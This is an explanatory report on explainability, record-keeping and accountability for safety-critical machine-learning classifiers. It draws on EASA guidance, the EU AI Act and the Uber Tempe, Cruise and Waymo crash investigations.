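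Before the system is used, the developer has to identify everyone other than the operators who needs an explanation, and choose methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help to find remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. They can describe the whole model or single outputs. EASA mentions heat maps as one method for image networks, though developers should first check that the maps depend on what the network learned. EASA also allows developers to choose a simpler model with a larger systematic error if it still meets the performance targets, partly because it is easier to explain, which is a mild version of Rudin's argument.

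**During use.** What the operator needs depends on how much the system does alone:

| Level | The system's role | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | Helps a person decide, for example where to divert a flight | Enough to use the suggestion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned to it in advance | Enough to work with it |
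| 2B | Shares goals and adjusts the plan with a person | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no operator | None |

EASA also considers timing. A system that lowers the landing gear should inform the crew first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency with only seconds to act, an explanation doesn't help, and pilots have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system works. The safety driver of a test vehicle is in the same position, so a display of what the vehicle has detected, with a warning when conditions differ from those it was tested in, would be more useful than reasons for each label. EASA asks for monitors of this kind, which check that inputs are in the expected range and that the system's confidence is high enough.

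EASA's guidance is weak in two places. It suggests that operators who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, but experiments on over-reliance suggest that these operators need the most help noticing errors. It also requires developers to ensure that explanations are valid without proposing a way to check this, although it suggests methods for most of its other requirements on explanations.

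After the system has been used, its records have to support the operator's safety monitoring, the developer's checks on performance over time, and accident investigations. Investigators must be able to use them to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find where the system and the operator stopped working together properly. Recording has to start automatically, either before the system starts or at the same time. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power.

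An investigator can compute explanations later from the inputs and an exact copy of the model, so the system doesn't have to record them. For the obstacle tree, the system would need to record at least the three feature values, the label, the time and the version of the tree. It would also need to keep the camera images, because if the outline detector made the mistake, the feature values would only show the result of that mistake.

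### How explanations enter a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one has evidence behind it. Part of a case for an improved obstacle classifier might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier rarely mislabels people | Error rates on test data, measured separately for wheelchair users, people with bicycles and other groups | A high error rate in one group |
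| Location never turns a person into "other" | A solver's proof | A single counterexample |
| The vehicle detects conditions it was not tested in | Tests with unfamiliar objects and weather | Confident labels for unfamiliar objects |
| Investigators can reconstruct any error | A trial reconstruction from the records | A missing input or model version |

Most explanations are better at refuting such claims than at supporting them. If a heat map highlights a copyright tag, the engineers know they have a problem, but they learn little if it highlights the horse, since the heat map for the next image may highlight something else. An exact sufficient reason can support a claim because it covers every object that matches it, but only if the solver's description of the model is correct.

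EASA requires developers to show first that they managed the data, training and testing properly, and calls explanation "impractical" without this evidence. Explanations then strengthen the case that the model has no unintended function. The evidence applies to a particular use, so developers who move an approved system to a different airport have to define the new operating conditions and extend the tests to cover them.

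### What regulators ask for

The main documents for other sectors are these:

- *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.
- *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) contains guiding principles from the US, Canadian and British medical regulators.
- The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, covers autonomous weapons.
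- Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act cover records, information and human oversight for high-risk systems.

| Document | What it asks about the system | Does it require explanations of individual decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Explanation methods for engineers and investigators, records of inputs and outputs | Yes, for operators who have to use, work with or override the outputs |
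| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument with evidence about data, design and tests | No |
| Medical-device principles | Intended use, performance, limits and, "when available", the logic | No, but they encourage them where they help the user |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing, controls that trained operators understand, and feedback on the system's status | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | No |
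| AI Act, Article 13 | Outputs that the user organisation can interpret, and instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Not directly, but the instructions must describe any ability to explain outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supervisors who can interpret, override and stop the system | Not directly, but supervisors must be able to interpret each output correctly |

Most of these documents call for information about the system. EASA's guidance is the main exception, and it is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026 it released for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which covers systems with a remote operator or none. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if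 someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

ISO/IEC (2025) describes methods for giving different groups the explanations they need in technical specification TS 6254. The specification applies across sectors, so developers still have to decide which labels in their own system are dangerous enough to need an explanation.

Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery to this sector-by-sector approach, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Act excludes military systems altogether. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, eight months later than for stand-alone systems.

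The three articles cover the safety components that Article 86 leaves out, such as those for gas supply and road traffic management, so suppliers of these components will have to build in logs and provide instructions.

Article 12 leaves the contents of the log mostly to the supplier, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For these, in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. The log can therefore omit an input that should have matched but did not. If an obstacle classifier kept only the inputs it labelled "person", it would lose the data on a woman it labelled "other". Developers who borrow this list for a vehicle should record every input around an incident, whatever the label.

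### If a system is reliable, why explain it?

Several philosophers doubt that a system with a good enough record needs explaining at all. Their case can be set out like this:

1. A safety-critical classifier exists to prevent harm.
2. Tests and experience can show how often it fails, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. If it fails rarely enough, it does its job.
4. Explanations cost money and sometimes accuracy, and they matter only as a means to some other end.
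5. So a classifier with a proven record doesn't need to be explained.

Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), supports this with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood, but trials showed that both drugs worked. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore prefers good evidence that something works to a plausible explanation of why it should.

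In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want explanations to serve other goals, such as finding bias or justifying a decision, and can often reach those goals more directly. For instance, an engineer can find out whether a classifier misses wheelchair users by testing it on them.

Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), says that an action and its consequences need explaining, not the machine that took the action. His "catch" is that people can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know this, he argues, they could write the rules themselves and would not need machine learning.

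Ruling out bad reasons for a classification takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones. For example, an engineer can know that distance from a crosswalk is an unacceptable reason for deciding that something isn't a person, without being able to write a rule that recognises people in every posture and light.

The claim that tests can show how often a system fails is easier to dispute. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because the hospital had sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. Ordinary test data would have confirmed the pattern, but people who read the model's rule saw the danger.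 London could correctly reply that a proper trial of the model in use would also have exposed the danger, but the patients in the trial would have borne the risk.

Explanations also show what to repair. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because its software has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. The speed record could look the same in both cases. The first car's software needs correcting, while the second case raises the question of whether the law should allow speeding to avoid an accident.

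Critics of explanation requirements also complain of a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues point out that human decisions are opaque too, and that the reasons people give for them are often unreliable. Drivers don't have to explain how their brains recognise pedestrians to get a licence. Salay and Czarnecki note that society assumes a mature, unimpaired adult sees well enough to drive.

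There are two good reasons to ask more of a machine than of a human driver. First, people know from experience how human drivers fail, such as by being tired, drunk or distracted, but a machine can make errors that hardly any human would, such as failing to recognize a woman as a person because she is away from a crosswalk. Second, a driver's odd habit affects one car, while a software fault affects every vehicle that runs the software. These reasons justify searching for unfamiliar, shared faults before a system goes on the road, but not demanding an explanation of every label, which no human driver could give. If a system causes far fewer injuries than people do, keeping it off the road until it meets that demand would lead to injuries it could have prevented.

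How strong the reliability argument is therefore depends on how much evidence "proven" requires.

### Three hundred million miles

Suppose a vehicle's true death rate is r per mile, and it has driven n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of such a clean record is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the average on American roads. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, has a similar calculation with a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years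 of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Suppose that its record reaches 270 million miles. The table shows what a record of that length could establish about deaths:

| Deaths in the record | Upper bound after 270 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
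|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 300 million |
| 1 | 1.8 | 474 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 630 million |

The answer depends on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. A count of every fatal crash that involved a Waymo would include this one, but a count of crashes that Waymo's software caused would not. A fair comparison has to count human drivers' crashes in the same way.

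The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. According to Waymo's published analyses, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 200, the reduction would be 80%. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction would be between about 77% and 83%. That would be good evidence that the cars are safer overall in the places where they drive.

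A record of 270 million miles would be weaker evidence about how a car handles any particular situation than about its overall safety. Suppose the car meets someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, away from any crossing, once in 50 million miles. In 270 million miles, it would meet about five such people. Even if it avoided all five, the 95% upper bound on its chance of hitting the next one would be 45%, since a car that hits such people 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of avoiding five in a row. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and an update can introduce a new fault.

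A system with a good injury record can also have faults that have not yet hurt anyone. A driverless car might enter roads closed for construction many times before it hits a worker, and its injury record would not show the fault until then.

### What a reason adds to a record

Unlike test driving, a sufficient reason can cover situations that no test vehicle has met. In the obstacle tree, "not near a crosswalk" guarantees the label "other" for four of the eight combinations of features. This shows that the tree will mislabel every person away from a crosswalk, at any hour and in any city, however many miles test vehicles have driven without trouble.

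But the reason doesn't give an error rate. It doesn't show how often people cross away from crosswalks, or how often the vehicle would brake anyway for an object labelled "other". Developers have to measure both on the road. If a vehicle meets one person crossing away from a crosswalk every 10,000 miles, the tree will mislabel 10,000 people in 100 million miles. Developers need only the reason and a count of those encounters to calculate this, and human drivers can collect the count before the classifier controls a car.

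Reasons can also support a safety claim. Suppose the developers replace the tree with the rule "person if U or W". An upright outline is then a sufficient reason for "person", so the developers don't have to test that case separately on crosswalks, side streets and car parks. But the guarantee covers only the step from the recorded features to the label. If the outline detector misses a woman behind a bicycle and the speed sensor misjudges her pace, the rule will label her "other", so the developers have to measure how often both fail together. For detectors built from large neural networks, exact reasons currently cover only small changes to the pixels, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from testing.

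Developers should rely on measured error rates for frequent situations, where evidence accumulates quickly. For rare situations that could kill someone, they need exact reasons for the classifier's decision if a program can compute them. If not, they need staged tests, such as moving a dummy with a bicycle across a dark road.

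## Reconstructing a misclassification and deciding who answers for it

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at 44 mph. Street lights lit the road, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The system had recorded the labels it gave her, so the NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

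### The labels, second by second

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system then labelled her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
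| 2.6 | bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system used the label to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane in the direction of traffic. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. None of these labels led it to predict that someone would walk across the road.

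Her earlier positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. But whenever the label changed, the system stopped using those positions and treated her as a new object. Keeping them might not have been enough, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the label had lasted long enough to provide a very short history, and the system still predicted that she would follow the lane.

The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from crosswalks. In one passage, the NTSB gives this as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. But elsewhere the NTSB states that the system could use pedestrians' speed to predict their path away from crosswalks, as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians.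 If so, the missing allowance explains the wrong prediction but not the wrong label. The obstacle tree, which uses the crosswalk to choose the label, matches only the first account. The published evidence does not establish why the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds it put her fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. Two of Uber's rules then prevented hard braking:

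- In an emergency, the system held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing.
- After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It would not do so merely to make the impact less severe.

The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as it began to plan a gentle slowdown. It had not warned Vasquez when the delay began. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

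The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service showed that a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such use. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone.

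### The official cause and the criminal case

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks
- Its ineffective oversight of operators
- Its lack of measures against operators becoming complacent
- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing

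It attributed the three failures at Uber to a poor safety culture.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gives no reasons. Polk also warned that the video of the collision probably does not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. The request was sensible, because NTSB investigators found the street considerably brighter than it looked in the footage, and a police officer driving the same car at night could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet.

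Houck reports in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

### A procedure for reconstructing an error

The Tempe investigation suggests a procedure that works for other classifiers too:

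1. Preserve the inputs, the exact software version, every label with its time, the thresholds and rules that turned labels into actions, and a record of what the operator saw and did.
2. Run the same inputs through the same version. If the labels differ from the recorded ones, something is missing from the record.
3. Trace what each label made the rest of the system do.
4. Change one factor, run everything again and see whether the outcome changes. Then try combinations.
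5. For each factor that made a difference, find out why it was there.

Most of this needs good records rather than an explanation method:

| Question about Tempe | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What was her label 2.6 seconds before impact? | The log |
| Why did the system expect her to stay still? | The label and the written rule for new objects |
| Would braking without the delay have helped? | A simulation without the delay |
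| Why did the classifier choose "vehicle"? | An explanation method, applied to the stored sensor data and a copy of the model |
| Why did the delay exist? | Design documents and interviews |

To explain the classifier's label, engineers could remove the bicycle from the sensor data and check whether the label became "pedestrian". They could also check how many people pushing bicycles were in the training data. The NTSB published no analysis of this kind. Uber still repaired much of the fault by changing the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which makes a wrong label less dangerous even if nobody knows its cause.

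### Changing one factor, then two

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s², at which the car needed about 27 metres to stop. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and after the crash it made this limit four times higher. A rough calculation shows what different rules would have done to the speed at impact, if she had still been in the way:

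| Change to the rules | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within the old limits | 30–35 mph |
| Let braking build up four times as fast, but keep the delay and the rule against braking only to soften a crash | 39 mph |
| Brake at once and let braking build up four times as fast | 22–23 mph |

An investigator who changed only the build-up limit would conclude that it was irrelevant, since the car never braked hard. But if the car had braked immediately, the same limit would have accounted for about 10 mph. Step 4 therefore includes combinations of changes. Contrastive explanations that contain two features have the same structure.

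Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results may be too favourable. But the simulated brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the time of the real impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Prompt, hard braking could therefore have made up for most of the time lost to wrong labels, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

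An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

Uber reran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version included several changes to braking and prediction, "as well as other changes". The test, which Uber ran itself, is evidence that the new software was better, but it can't show which change improved the result.

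Asking why each factor was present leads from the software to the company. Uber put two employees in each test car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. When it did check, mostly after someone had reported a problem, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even trained operators for such crossings, so its engineers must have had information about them.

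Arizona's oversight was also limited. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's committee on self-driving cars met only twice, and that the state had collected no information from companies to monitor their safety.

### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

A classifier can also mislabel an event. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

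Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the system had classified the crash as a side impact. The system's rule after a side impact was to move out of traffic, but after a frontal collision with a person the car should have stayed where it was. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

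The procedure suggests that engineers could improve how the car classifies collisions, or make it stay still after any collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The second repair works even when the label is wrong, as does Uber's change to tracking. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a crash.

Cruise faced penalties over what it told regulators. By the time staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but they had trouble with the internet connection while playing it and did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway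 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

Cruise had the records it needed to reconstruct the event. An investigator can use good records to determine what happened only if the company hands them over and points out what matters.

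### Waymo: repairs and comparisons

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it while the bus's red lights were flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses between August and November. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall of about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported further cases after the update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

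A repair also tests the explanation behind it, because the error should stop if engineers have identified the real cause and removed it. If the error continues, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, or the repair didn't do what they intended. The school buses carried cameras that recorded cars passing illegally, so the district could check the repair without relying on Waymo's data.

Another investigation shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA began to investigate whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at the start of the school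 day. Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver was going as fast as the car when the child appeared, but a driver who expected children might already have been going more slowly. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a report that gives only one can mislead.

### What companies have to record and report

The Tempe car kept far more data than most rules require. None of the recorders described below has to store the labels a classifier gave to objects. An event data recorder, a car's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, stores data such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. The EU has required one in all new cars since July 2024. The US does not require them but regulates what they store, and a rule adopted in December 2024 extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. For cars that can keep themselves in lane without supervision, UN Regulation 157 also requires a record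 of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

California's rules are closer to what an investigator needs. A company that wants to offer driverless cars to the public there must equip them to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and must keep the data for three years. An investigator can use the data to reproduce the classifier's labels, but only with the same software version the car was running.

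Companies also have to report crashes. Under the June 2025 version of NHTSA's standing order, they have five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. They report less serious crashes monthly. The report includes the software version and a description of what happened, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep both confidential. The public may therefore know about a crash but have no information that would help explain it.

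### Who must answer, to whom and for what

Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a definition of accountability that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg drew from the social sciences. Under this definition, one party must give an account of a particular matter to another, who has the right to demand it and can penalize a failure to give it. Kacianka and Pretschner note that definitions differ on whether a bad account also deserves a penalty.

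In practice these powers belong to different bodies:

| Who answered | To whom | For what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | A criminal court | Endangering Herzberg | Three years' probation |
| Uber | The NTSB | Its design and oversight | A published report and one recommendation |
| Uber | Arizona's governor | The safety of its testing | Suspension |
| Uber | Herzberg's family | Her death | A settlement |
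| Arizona | The NTSB | Its oversight of testing | Two recommendations |
| Cruise | NHTSA and federal prosecutors | Its reports on the crash | $2 million in payments |

The National Transportation Safety Board gave the fullest explanation of the Tempe crash, but it could not punish anyone, and US law bars either side in a civil suit for damages from using its report as evidence. Prosecutors could seek punishment but took much longer. Cruise's federal payments were for failing to report its own crash properly, not for the injury.

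### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for certain harms that learning machines cause. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their arguments combine like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
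2. A machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have foreseen.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for those actions.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The first premise is too strong. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites a child, even though the owner could not foresee which child or when. Knowing about the danger and failing to take precautions is enough to make someone responsible. Sparrow considers a version of this reply, in which a commander accepts responsibility for the risks of sending out an autonomous weapon. He answers that the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. That is a reasonable objection to treating the commander as if he had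 picked the target, but it doesn't excuse using the weapon without adequate safeguards.

The second premise is true of some learned classifiers, but a classifier is only part of a system. People write many of the rules that determine what happens after it outputs a label.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute for the systems in these crashes. Kacianka and Pretschner make the same point, and conclude that an investigation should continue until it identifies a person or institution. If the final conclusion were true, no one would deserve blame, but victims could still be compensated, because product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless.

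Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels at Tempe, but engineers chose to discard the pedestrian's earlier positions and to delay braking, and managers chose to use one operator and rarely check on her. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of people crossing away from crosswalks. The argument therefore fails for this crash. It would be stronger if a company had tested its system thoroughly and provided working safeguards, but its learned classifier still made a mistake that no test gave reason to expect.

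The Tempe crash raised a different problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, and the decisions that made the crash possible were spread among them. Each person may have done too little to be guilty of a crime, although together they made the system dangerous. They were still responsible, even if criminal law could not hold them to account.

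### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a nearby human operator who had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

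Tempe fits this description in one respect: the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. The NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and that they watch it less closely the more reliable it is. This is a form of the over-reliance seen in experiments. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to NPR, her lawyer told the judge that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

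But Vasquez could have taken control at any moment, she had training for people crossing away from crosswalks, and she broke a rule she knew about. The prosecutor told the judge she had "one job and one job only". It is hard to see her as a scapegoat for a crash she could not have prevented. Elish's point still applies to how blame was distributed. Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked whether she was doing the task, yet it faced no criminal charge.

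Reconstructing the crash can't settle how to divide the blame. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and so would Volvo's braking system. Naming the lack of one rather than the other as the "probable cause" depends on a view about whose job it was to prevent the crash.

Operators can also get more of the blame because the evidence about them is better. While the investigation was still going on, Kacianka and Pretschner observed that it was easiest to prove what the safety driver had done and much harder to prove what Uber had done or known, and when. A camera had filmed the driver's face for the whole trip, but no comparable recording exists of the meetings where Uber decided to delay braking.

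Some laws now assign responsibility in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how an approved car drives itself, and generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify important safety information. A California law in force since July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Such laws keep an operator from becoming the default defendant, but the company still has to find out what went wrong.

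### When someone else holds the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people that several organisations control. The company using the system often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but it may not log the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn.

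Suppose a lender buys credit scores from a supplier and refuses an applicant in June. The supplier replaces its model in August, and the applicant challenges the refusal in October. The lender can show her data and score, but it can't run a corrected record through the old model to establish whether the score would have changed, and nobody can if the supplier has deleted that model.

The Tempe investigation had the same weakness, although the investigators had much more power than a loan applicant. They could check the car's speed and braking because Volvo's modules had recorded these independently of Uber's system. But they depended on Uber for the labels and predictions, and Uber gave them a summary of the data and a playback. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and the record is damaging to the company. If Uber had been less cooperative, as Cruise later was, the NTSB would have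 had no other source for the most important part of the timeline.

Companies that buy a classifier can reduce this problem through the contract. It should require the supplier to:

- record the version and configuration behind every decision
- keep old versions in working order for as long as someone can bring a claim
- give investigators access to them
- announce changes before they take effect

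A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, so the law has to help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This makes deleting an old version of a model much riskier for a manufacturer than storing it. The directive covers injuries and damage to property, so it would help someone hit by a car but not an applicant refused a loan.
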